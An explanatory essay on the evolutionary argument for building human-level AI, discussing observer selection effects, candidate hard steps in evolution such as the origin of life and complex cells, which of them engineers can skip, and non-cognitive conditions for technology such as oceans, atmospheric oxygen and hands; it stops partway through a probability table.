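# Which hard steps in evolution bear on the difficulty of building AI

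## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Some philosophers and computer scientists infer that people, who do have foresight, should be able to build machines of comparable intelligence. This is the evolutionary argument for the feasibility of human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a system that matches people in virtually all the tasks that matter to them. The argument is weaker if our ancestors came through one or more very improbable stages, because the evolution of intelligence on Earth would then have depended on luck. How much weaker depends on which stages were improbable, since engineers do not have to repeat every stage of evolution to build AI.

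The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He held that the existence of several intelligent species "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same". He compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and a few decades after the first successes, aircraft had far surpassed these animals.

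The comparison rests on a claim about search. The number of possibilities a designer must examine to find the best assembly of parts for some function usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the designer works in stages, making subassemblies and then joining them, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. Moravec thought that biological evolution faces the same limits as technology and gets around them in the same way, with amino acids, proteins, cells and organs as its subassemblies. He concluded that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

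Not everyone at the time accepted so close a parallel. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), notes on a related paper filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objects that evolution could not produce some possible designs. It adds that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that had not yet acquired sex. Engineers may therefore have routes that evolution lacked, and the age of life on Earth is a poor measure of how long evolution took to find intelligence itself.

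David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, we can produce AI before long. It follows that there will be AI, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention stops us. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, a far more cautious estimate than Moravec's in 1976 that electronics could close the gap in computing speed within ten years. The second premise rests on the idea that if a process without intelligence could produce intelligence, people using theirs should be able to do it much faster.

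Chalmers anticipates the objection that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, so he includes the phrase "mechanically and nonmiraculously" in both premises. This makes the second premise safer, since it no longer applies if evolution was extraordinarily lucky. But the first premise now includes the claim that no such luck was involved, which Chalmers calls plausible without arguing for it further.

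### The premises one by one

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned the claim about luck into a premise of its own. What they call the argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about the space of possible algorithms: how hard is it to search that space and find one that yields human-level intelligence on hardware that people can actually build? In slightly shortened form it runs:

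1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

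(They also discuss a sister argument, in which engineers rerun evolution on fast computers; that one turns on estimates of computing power.)

Biological evidence establishes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. The argument therefore depends on whether it was non-hard for evolution to produce intelligence and, if so, whether it is also non-hard for engineers.

Premise 3 carries the conclusion over from evolution to human engineers. In its favour, people have solved problems that evolution did not. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution works with large populations over many generations, and random mutation explores improvements close to what already exists. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use directed design, in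 which they plan, copy, test parts separately and tolerate designs that do not work yet. On this view, the difficulty that evolution overcame is an upper bound on the difficulty for engineers, which should be lower. Shulman allows that the speed-up may vary between problems, so premise 3 could fail if people's large advantage in building aircraft does not extend to building minds.

The argument also risks being circular. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about programmers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone who expects programmers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution has no use for the argument, since evolutionary difficulty would not change their forecast. Premise 3 is useful only to someone moderately optimistic, who expects engineers to match evolution but not to far surpass it.

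### The observer selection effect

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weaker support for Premise 2 than it seems, because of an observer selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, so human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In either scenario, any civilisation that examines its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where intelligence failed to evolve have no observers.

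The astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, explained the logic with a barn. A farmer is losing wheat and wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. This seems to count against the rats, until he recalls that he used a mousetrap, which would hardly have caught a rat in any case. In general, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses A and B by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to that evidence:

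odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A) ÷ (probability of the evidence if B)

With the mousetrap, both probabilities are close to 1 (unless mice are very rare), so their ratio is also close to 1 and the farmer has learned almost nothing. Carter applied this reasoning to life. Let A be the hypothesis that life is common on habitable planets and B the hypothesis that it is very rare. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would favour A, but finding it on our own favours neither, since we could only have begun the inquiry on a planet with life. The same holds for human-level intelligence.

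Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. We can infer from this that sonar is probably not absurdly hard to evolve, because people could have found themselves on a planet without bats or dolphins. Shulman and Bostrom give a numerical example. Suppose that echolocation occurs on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as probable as the first. We can't make such an update for intelligence, or for anything else that intelligence required, so the fact that sonar and intelligence both evolved here doesn't show that they are about equally difficult to engineer.

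This also weakens Moravec's comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects are good evidence that flight is achievable, because our existence did not require them to fly. Human intelligence is a different sort of evidence, because we could not consider the question without it. The octopuses and crows that Moravec described are better evidence, since their intelligence evolved separately from ours and the selection effect does not guarantee that observers will find such animals around them. But the effect covers everything on the direct line to humans, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it could conceal extreme luck in the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System. Overcoming this problem requires evidence that could have turned out differently: the timing of particular developments, innovations outside the human line, and direct knowledge of the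 biology.

How much one's own existence should count as evidence is disputed, and the two leading positions give different answers here. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. She then judges each scenario by the share of those observers who would see what she sees. Every civilisation sees that it evolved, so this observation leaves the odds between the two scenarios unchanged. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things equal, she should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began with even odds would then hold Non-hard Intelligence to be about 10^1000 times as likely as its rival, and practically no finding about fossils or brains could reverse that. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this strongly supports the evolutionary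 argument, but on nearly a priori grounds, and that the same principle has consequences many find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives a positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The reasoning about individual steps below follows the self-sampling assumption, under which empirical evidence can still change the conclusion.

### Hard steps, easy steps and the candidates

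So far, "hard" has described the whole path from lifeless chemistry to human beings. Dividing that path into steps lets us ask where luck might have been needed. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, distinguishes hard steps from easy ones by comparing their expected waiting times with the habitable window, the period during which Earth can support complex life. This window is usually estimated at about 5.5 billion years, of which roughly one billion remain. A *hard step* is needed for intelligent life, but its expected waiting time, once everything it depends on is in place, is much longer than the window. An *easy step* is also needed, but its expected waiting time is short compared with the window, so it is almost certain to happen on a suitable planet.

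Carter illustrates hard steps with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy for someone allowed hundreds of throws and hard for someone allowed only a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws, and a dozen throws bring success about one time in four. Carter defines a hard step in evolution more strictly, as one whose expected wait is much longer than the time available. The chance of completing such a step is roughly the time available divided by the expected wait. If a step takes 550 billion years on average, it will happen in time on about one planet in a hundred. The chance of completing two such steps in sequence is below one in ten thousand.

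The expected wait for a hard step describes planets in general, but on Earth the step must have happened within the window, or nobody would be here to measure how long it took. Hard steps range from those that succeed on one planet in a hundred to those that succeed on 1 in 10^1000. A step can also be momentous without being hard. Eyes transformed animal life, yet image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). Because such repetition suggests that a step is not improbable, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, whose criteria the paper reports, required a candidate to have happened only once in the history of life. A step that seems to have happened only once is not necessarily hard, since other lineages may have made the same step and died out.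 Barrow and Tipler tried to guard against that by admitting only traits that depend on many genes, reasoning that such traits rarely vanish without leaving traces in the descendants.

The main candidates, from the oldest to the most recent, are these (Gyr stands for a billion years and Myr for a million):

| Step | Approximate date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | at least 3.8 Gyr ago | Shulman |
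| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 3.5 Gyr ago | Carter |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | 1.8 to 2.5 Gyr ago | Carter |
| Sex | 1.2 Gyr ago | Carter |
| Animals | 0.6 Gyr ago | Carter |
| Nervous systems | by 0.56 Gyr ago | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Human cognition and language | within the last 6 Myr, after the split from chimpanzees | Shulman and Bostrom |

The older dates are less certain. Carter says the apparent remains of photosynthesising bacteria from 3.5 Gyr ago are "not quite certainly" what they seem. The date for complex cells is a range because they were definitely present 1.8 Gyr ago, but some evidence puts them as far back as 2.5 Gyr ago.

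Researchers disagree about which of these steps belong on the list. When Mills and colleagues surveyed the published proposals, the five most popular were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Of these, only photosynthesis arose outside our own ancestry, but humans needed the oxygen it produced. Carter's 2007 list includes sex, which is not among the five. Neither list includes nervous systems. The table includes them because Shulman and Bostrom single them out as something that evolved only once and could therefore have been arbitrarily difficult, and because they are the first item with an obvious connection to thinking.

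In 1983 Carter concluded that the evolution leading to humans included at least one highly improbable step and probably no more than two. The number rose later, when new estimates cut the time that Earth has left. Mills and colleagues report that the two steps he had in mind were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". By the second, he presumably meant some change in cognition and behaviour after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos.

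Premise 2 would be false if either the genetic code or the breakthrough in the brain was a hard step, and equally far from true if the two were equally improbable. But the two cases have different implications for building AI. If only the genetic code was hard, most planets like Earth are lifeless, but a programmer doesn't have to repeat that step and can take the rest of evolution as evidence that ordinary search can solve the remaining problems. If the breakthrough in the brain was hard, the improbable step may be the one the programmer has to reproduce. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on which step was hard, not just on whether there was a hard step somewhere in our history.

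## Which improbable steps engineers can skip

Programmers can plainly do without the genetic code. Other candidates are less clear-cut, and sorting them takes a test. A step can be very hard for evolution and still be no obstacle to building AI, for any of four reasons:

- The machine does not need the product. A program has no use for lungs or an immune system.
- Civilisation already has the product, or something else that does its job.
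- The obstacle exists only for blind search, and people who plan ahead do not meet it.
- People can copy the product instead of working it out again.

A step is relevant to the difficulty of building AI only if none of these conditions applies. The remaining steps were hard because workable algorithms are rare, and nobody can copy what they produced.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electrical power, so their designers need not reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. Molecular evolution may have taken up a large part of all the selection that took place on Earth. People also already have fire and breathable oxygen, without which there might have been no technology. Engineers can also copy existing solutions, which evolution mostly cannot do. Crows cannot take a useful circuit from octopuses, but people can dissect the nervous systems of both and train machines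 on text that other people have written.

### Where blind search fails

The difficulty is clearest in nuclear fission, one of Shulman's examples of a problem that people solved and evolution did not. A chain reaction sustains itself only when enough fissile material is in one place, and a smaller amount gives no useful power. An organism that gathered a little uranium would gain nothing and might poison itself, so selection would not favour gathering more. Physicists succeeded because they could use theory to predict what a complete reactor would do before building any part of it.

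In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider when designers can expect to beat evolution at enhancing human beings. They ask of every proposed change why, if it is an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. We may want something other than to leave as many descendants as possible. Or evolution may have lacked a tool, material or technique that we have. The first two answers mostly help someone who adjusts an existing body, which takes far less skill than evolution's, just as it is easier to fit new wheels to a car than to design the car. AI developers are designing a whole system, so they have to rely mainly on the third answer, the limits of evolution itself.

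Some of these limits concern materials. DNA codes only for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that cells release by splitting a molecule of ATP, their usual fuel. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that evolution could not have produced diamond tooth enamel or a titanium skeleton, and was unlikely to produce high-performance silicon chips.

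Evolution is also limited in how it searches for designs. A better design may lie several mutations away from the present one, and every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce in competition with its relatives, since evolution cannot set an unfinished design aside. A harmful first mutation usually disappears before the second one occurs, because its carriers leave fewer offspring. A neutral one may spread by chance, but more often it dies out. A population can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse even though some large change would improve it. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the human appendix as an example. Losing it would probably have helped our ancestors. A surgeon can remove it in one operation, but evolution would have to shrink it gradually, and selection works against each small step because a smaller appendix becomes infected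 more easily.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of changes that must come together. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that if a transition needs one particular combination of N elements, each with two possible states, the rate at which chance produces it falls as 2^−N. With 100 elements there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. An engineer who can test each element by itself needs at most 200 tests.

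But this advantage depends on being able to tell that a part is right before the whole thing works. Planning does not help a burglar open a combination lock, and he has to try the combinations unless he finds the number written down. A programmer is in the same position if workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and nothing short of a complete one shows any promise. The number of possibilities alone does not determine whether a problem is like this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, far too many to search at random in the age of the universe. Yet most proteins fold within seconds, because they have evolved sequences that guide the chain towards its final shape.

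Useful mutations also spread slowly. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage s, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. For the mutation to spread from one in 10,000 individuals to half the population, this ratio must grow about 10,000-fold, which takes roughly 9.2 ÷ s generations. For an advantage of 0.1%, Bostrom and Sandberg calculate 9,200 human generations, or 230,000 years. Even an advantage of 10%, which is very large for natural selection, takes 2,300 years. A software company can send an improvement to every copy of a program within days.

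Finally, evolution seldom selects for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point to the contest between parasites and immune systems, which drives selection without increasing intelligence, and to the repeated removal of mutations that have always been lethal. Greater intelligence also has drawbacks. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (60% in newborns), and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. In a dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from better learning. So even a step in the evolution of the brain could have been improbable because food was scarce or lives were short, obstacles that an engineer with a power supply would not face.

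### The cellular steps

The origin of life may have been the most improbable step. A protein folds easily because selection has shaped its sequence, but before life began there was no selection, and perhaps no reliable process for assembling long molecules. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the expected wait for life to begin could have been immense. They do not claim to know that it was, because published estimates and models of the probability that life begins on a suitable planet differ by as much as 100 orders of magnitude.

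This step gave organisms a way to build copies of themselves and pass on instructions that later generations could modify. According to *Survival*, a text from the think tank Antikythera, open-ended evolution needs a von Neumann constructor, a device that builds things from a description and can build itself. Any such constructor is also a Turing machine, so it can in principle carry out any computation. People already have general-purpose computation in every ordinary processor. They can copy programs with a single command, and processors don't have to build themselves because factories make them.

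Complex cells are a stranger case because there are specific reasons to doubt that the first ones could have survived. These cells contain mitochondria, which supply most of their usable energy and descend from free-living bacteria. The host of the original bacterium was apparently an archaeon, a single-celled organism without a nucleus, and it is unclear how the bacterium got inside. Complex cells today can swallow an object by folding their outer membrane around it, but this takes elaborate machinery that only complex cells have.

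Once inside, the bacteria endangered the host. Whenever some of them burst, their DNA could enter the host's genome, bringing introns with it. Introns are stretches of sequence that interrupt a gene, and the cell has to cut them out before it can make a working protein. Modern complex cells have spliceosomes that cut them out and a nucleus that keeps unfinished gene transcripts away from the protein-making machinery. The first host had neither, so the spread of introns would have left it with few working proteins. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a tiny population had to evolve these defences before accumulating damage drove it to extinction.

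Whether or not events went exactly like this, engineers don't face the same problem. They don't need an equivalent of mitochondria, which gave cells more energy, because computers run on mains electricity. Introns were difficult only because every version of the cell had to stay alive. A programmer who finds that imported code has damaged a program can restore yesterday's copy and take as long as necessary to repair the damage, because a saved design doesn't die out in the meantime.

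Sex may not be a separate step from the origin of complex cells. Fossil red algae provide firm evidence of sex only well after complex cells appeared, but the two may have arisen together. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include sex in their model mainly because its frequency is so uncertain. Its evolution is puzzling because a sexual parent passes on only half of its genes to each offspring, a disadvantage that the benefits have to outweigh. One benefit is that a single descendant can inherit useful mutations from different ancestors, whereas an asexual lineage has to wait for each in turn. Programmers also combine useful changes from different sources whenever they merge two people's work. Adding recombination to an evolutionary algorithm, in which a computer varies and selects candidate programs, takes a few lines of code.

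Multicellularity was probably not a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 apparently independent origins. Animals evolved only once, but they matter for AI because of their nervous systems, not because their cells stick together. Multicellularity made large bodies with specialised cells possible, and engineers can build large machines with specialised parts by connecting components. Shulman observes that engineers do not need to design multicellularity because they already have computers.

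### Did the genome already hold part of the answer?

In *What is Thought?* (2004), the physicist Eric Baum gives a reason not to dismiss the early steps too quickly. He argues that evolution did most of the computation needed to produce minds and stored the result in DNA as a compact program, leaving individual brains comparatively little to do. Baum expected general AI to be considerably harder to build than other writers thought.

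The AI researcher Shane Legg argued that the important insights lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so engineers need to reproduce only the last part of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the organisation of the genome was already a valuable representation, some of the relevant work was done much earlier. A representation here is a way of writing designs down. In a good one, small random changes to the text often produce sensible changes in the thing it describes.

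Baum, quoted at length by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, estimates that the human genome contains a program of only 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, although the raw genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. He estimates that roughly 10^35 creatures lived and died in the course of evolution's search. Trying every possible program in order of length would reach only programs of about 116 bits after 10^35 trials, so evolution cannot have found ours that way. A method whose effort grew only as the fourth power of the program's length would need about 4 × 10^31 trials for 80 million bits, fewer than the number of creatures. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008), a later paper, uses a figure of 10^44 creatures, but this raises the limit for exhaustive search only to about 146 bits, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact number.

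Part of the explanation is ordinary hill climbing, which keeps each small change that helps. Baum thinks that evolution also improved its own search method. In flies, the gene *ey* amounts to an instruction to build an eye at a certain place, and the Hox genes similarly control which structures grow where. Once such genes existed, mutation could rearrange whole instructions instead of altering single letters of DNA. A single mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings where it normally has small balancing organs. Limbs work on the same principle, because the genome has no separate plan for each muscle, nerve and blood vessel. Muscles attach to whatever bones there are, nerves grow towards muscles, and vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. So when a mutation lengthens a bone, the other tissues adapt and the limb still works.

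Sex also belongs on Baum's list, because it speeds up the accumulation of useful information and lets a population tolerate more mutation. Introns belong there too, because in suitable positions they make recombination more likely to exchange complete functional pieces instead of cutting through them, though this was controversial when Baum wrote. If he is right, the introns that threatened the first complex cells later improved evolution's ability to search.

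Most of these are advantages for a process that works by random mutation, so they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rerun evolution on a computer. A simulation that began with a poor representation might never make progress. The advantages are much less important to a designer, who does not mutate programs at random and already has notations in which a single line calls a complete procedure. Baum's 2008 project was an attempt to give human programmers a library of such modules.

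There is also evidence that a search process can improve its own representation without DNA. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues let self-replicating computer programs evolve and found that they became better at adapting in two ways. Changes in the effects of mutations helped the programs readapt to environments their ancestors had met, and higher mutation rates helped them adapt to entirely new ones. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) offers a theoretical reason to expect this: a developmental system can pick up regularities from past selection much as a learning algorithm generalises from its training examples.

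Living organisms can evolve in this direction during an experiment. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes work published in 2025 by Barnett and colleagues, who repeatedly forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence that mutated very readily and so acted as a genetic switch. Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, found that a small fraction of mutations made later mutations more likely to be beneficial. These results make it unlikely that a searchable representation in general was a hard step. They bear less on the Hox genes, because a stretch of DNA that mutates easily falls far short of a toolkit for building bodies.

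Baum also thinks that DNA supplies content as well as a good notation, and this part of his claim is harder to set aside. The content is a set of built-in biases that let a child learn a language or make sense of objects from little experience. If minds need such biases, engineers have to put them into a machine or find a way for the machine to acquire them. But the remaining objection concerns early animals and their brains, not the origin of life or complex cells. Biases about how to learn can hardly be older than the nervous systems that do the learning, and Baum's best examples of meaningful genes concern the body plans of animals. *Ey* is the fly's version of PAX6, which Shulman and Bostrom trace to the common ancestor of all animals with eyes. They allow that some obscure mechanism of similar age may have been essential to the later intelligence of both octopuses and humans, and may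 have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

Baum's account of why the genome matters is also open to doubt. He attributes the ability to generalise to compactness, because a short program that copes with many situations must have captured something about the world. A reviewer of Baum's *What Is Thought?* in *Metapsychology* objects that WinZip makes files much smaller, yet nobody supposes that it understands them, and that Baum gives no reason to think a better compressor would. So even if the genome is as compact as Baum estimates, this does not show that an AI developer needs anything like it.

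### Easy for evolution, hard for engineers

The test removes obstacles that were hard for evolution but are easy for engineers. Premise 3 of the evolutionary argument also requires that whatever was non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. This does not follow automatically, because "non-hard" means that a planet full of organisms will probably succeed within a few billion years, which is a very large amount of searching.

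Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of the world's nervous systems in one year. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16. Much of the simulated work would be unnecessary because natural selection is wasteful, but they could not say whether a better method would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Evolution also tested its designs in the physical world, while a programmer may need extra computation to simulate a realistic environment.

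Designing a mind by hand avoids this problem but could be difficult for another reason. A post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that a general and evolvable brain might be a very large toolbox of mental modules that can be connected in many ways. Evolution could have made the modules one after another, with ample time for each, so none need have been improbable, but engineers would still face an enormous job. Baum has a similar view and thinks that working out any one module would take at least a doctoral dissertation. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that medical attempts merely to repair what evolution has built often fail, so it would be rash to assume that we generally design better.

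Baum (2008) considers both simulated evolution and hand-coding hopeless, the first because it would take too much computation and the second because the complexity is beyond people. One of his arguments against hand-coding would also rule out evolution. He says that finding compact programs that fit the data is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Evolution faced the same limit, but succeeded because it needed only a good enough program, not the most compact one. Engineers can settle for that too. Baum's point about the number of modules is stronger because it doesn't depend on any single problem being intractable.

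Baum's own paper contains an idea for avoiding much of that labour. He writes that people cannot inspect the modules in their heads, just as Microsoft Word users cannot see its code, but they can say what a module is for and give examples of its inputs and outputs. He expected this information to give programmers "a huge jump on evolution". Text written by people contains enormous numbers of such examples, and the companies that train language models on it neither rerun evolution nor write each module by hand.

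## Conditions for technology that are not cognitive

Several lineages of animals have large brains and behave cleverly, but only ours has smelted metal or built a radio. Perhaps human-level thinking is very hard to reach from the level of a dolphin or a crow. But a species also needs a suitable body, way of life and planet to develop technology. If other clever animals lacked one of these, their lack of technology is weak evidence of how hard human-level thinking is to evolve. The missing condition also would not delay AI developers, who already have hands, furnaces and power stations.

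Astronomers have also found no sign of technology on other planets. A condition that varies between planets could explain this, but it could not explain why chimpanzees, which live on the same planet as we do, have no technology.

### Land, air and fire

Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, argue that a planet needs both oceans and continents to produce technology, because complex life has to start in water and technology has to start on land. Water supports soft bodies, brings them dissolved nutrients and shields them from ultraviolet light. Land offers more varied habitats and favours limbs that can grip and handle things, and an animal in the sea is unlikely to master fire or electricity. They calculate that Earth would meet this condition with between 0.3 and 1.2 times its present surface water. More water would cover nearly all the land,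 and less would leave the mid-ocen ridges too shallow under water to keep plate tectonics stable. Because planets probably receive very different amounts of water, they estimate that only 0.02% to 1% of habitable planets have both oceans and continents.

They also require at least 500 million years of plate tectonics, the movement of separate plates of crust over the planet's interior. Colliding plates raise mountains, and erosion carries their phosphorus to the sea, where it feeds the organisms that produce oxygen. Moving continents also create and destroy isolated habitats, so new species form faster. Stern and Gerya put the fraction of suitable planets with lasting plate tectonics below 0.17. Multiplying the two fractions leaves fewer than one planet in 500, and perhaps fewer than one in 30,000.

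These figures are very rough. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* cites an estimate of a few per cent for a favourable distribution of land and water, which is above Stern and Gerya's whole range. Geologists also disagree about when plate tectonics began. Stern and Gerya date the present episode to between 1,000 and 541 million years ago, when animals appeared, but many researchers think it started more than 2.5 billion years ago. If so, plates were moving for well over a billion years before there were any animals. Stern and Gerya also set the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence equal to the product of their two fractions. This assumes that intelligence will follow once the geology is right, so their result is not evidence that it will.

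Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) use statistics to reach a similar view of water in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*. They estimate that ocean worlds, most of them with water under ice, outnumber planets with land by about 10,000 to one. If technology arose as readily in oceans as on land, only one technological species in 1,000 to 10,000 would live on land. Our living on land would be less surprising if technology seldom arises in water. But Lingam and colleagues also suggest that oceans may not stay habitable for long enough, or that few of them may have suitable conditions at all.

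The physical disadvantages of water are better established. Water is about 800 times as dense as air, so an animal moving at a given speed meets roughly 800 times as much drag. Visibility is only about 80 metres even in pure water. Raw materials and sources of energy are also harder to get under water.

Fire is the most important of these sources. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and early metalworkers reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, set the threshold for open fires at 18% oxygen in the air. In experiments with paper, nothing burned below about 16%, and ignition was unlikely below 18.5% and certain only above 20%. Animals can live with less oxygen. About 2% is enough for a millimetre-long body with a simple circulation, and about 12% for one the size of the smallest mammals. A planet could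 therefore have intelligent animals and no fire, which Balbi and Frank call the oxygen bottleneck. Such animals might concentrate sunlight or use volcanic heat instead, but neither is as portable or as widely available as burning wood.

Earth's air now contains 21% oxygen. A first rise, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, raised it to at most 2%, and a second began about 750 million years ago. By the Carboniferous period, 300 to 400 million years ago, oxygen had reached a pressure of about 0.3 bar, or roughly 30% of today's air pressure, according to *Limitation of atmospheric composition by combustion-explosion in exoplanetary atmospheres* (2018). Fossil charcoal survives from fires that lightning started. Balbi and Frank think oxygen may have fallen back to a level too low for fire around 180 to 200 million years ago and stayed there for a few tens of millions of years.

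So for about nine-tenths of Earth's history, no animal could have lit a fire, however intelligent it was. Mills and colleagues attribute all of the delay before humans appeared to environmental conditions of this kind. But every crow, elephant and ape has lived in air in which wood burns, so oxygen cannot explain why none of them uses fire. Fuel and metal ores were also available to these animals. Plate tectonics may have helped to form some of the ores, since Stern and Gerya report that one major type of copper deposit is missing from rocks 1.0 to 1.6 billion years old, a period when they think Earth had no moving plates. But land animals had access to copper by the time apes appeared.

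An unstable climate seems to have held back even humans. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, when our species was already roughly 300,000 years old. Growing populations and accumulated knowledge may explain part of the delay, but people in several distant regions are unlikely to have all become clever enough to farm at about the same time.

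### Dolphins, octopuses and hands

Dolphins recognise themselves in mirrors, learn from one another and use simple tools. They also live in groups and care for their young for years. But they have flippers and live in water, so even a dolphin with a human mind could not chip a stone blade or melt copper. The absence of dolphin technology is therefore not evidence about how hard it was for dolphins to evolve human-level thinking.

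Octopuses have excellent manipulators, but their lives are short. Shallow-water species usually live for one or two years, as *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* reports, and some cold-water and deep-sea species for an estimated seven to ten. In both groups the animals breed once and die after the eggs hatch. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* reports that a mother lays from about a hundred to tens of thousands of eggs, of which very few need to survive. She guards them but dies before her offspring are adults. Researchers have extended octopuses' lives by removing the optic gland, which controls this behaviour, but the animals then stopped caring for their eggs.

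Learning can be worthwhile even for short-lived animals. Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, simulated animals that had to learn how to get at certain foods, and found that a short life could favour better learning, because a slow learner would die before it had eaten much. *The importance of life history and population regulation* presents a model in which simple forms of social learning also evolve in short-lived species. Fruit flies, which are short-lived, copy one another's choice of mates.

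A short life is a more serious obstacle to technology than to intelligence. Nobody works out how to build a furnace alone; people learn most of the skills from others over many years, and then add a little. Most octopuses live alone, and what one of them discovers usually dies with it. An animal can evolve a large brain without much company, but it cannot accumulate a culture. The claim about brains fits the finding in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (the group that includes octopuses and squid).

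A grasping hand lets an animal make tools, and upright walking lets it carry them, but neither upright walking nor a long thumb was enough to produce technology. According to *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions*, the long human thumb needed little change from the hand of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, and capuchin monkeys and gelada baboons evolved similar proportions independently. *Australopithecus afarensis* walked upright more than three million years ago with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. The details of the hand do matter, since *A. afarensis* probably could not make stone tools because of the joint at the base of its little finger, according to biomechanical work cited in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025).

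### A rare body or a rare algorithm

Some invented numbers show how a bodily explanation for our being the only technological species affects the case that minds like ours are rare. Suppose there is a 20% probability that the algorithms behind human thinking are rare, so that evolution seldom finds them even when it starts from a clever animal. Suppose there is also an independent 20% probability that clever animals rarely have the body and circumstances that technology needs. If either hypothesis is true, we expect to be the only technological species on Earth. If both are false, the chance of finding no other is only 10%.

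| Algorithm | Body and circumstances | Probability at first | Chance of finding no other species | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | rare | 4% | 100% | 9% |
| rare | common | 16% | 100% | 38% |
| common | rare | 16% | 100% | 38% |
| common | common | 64% | 10% | 15% |

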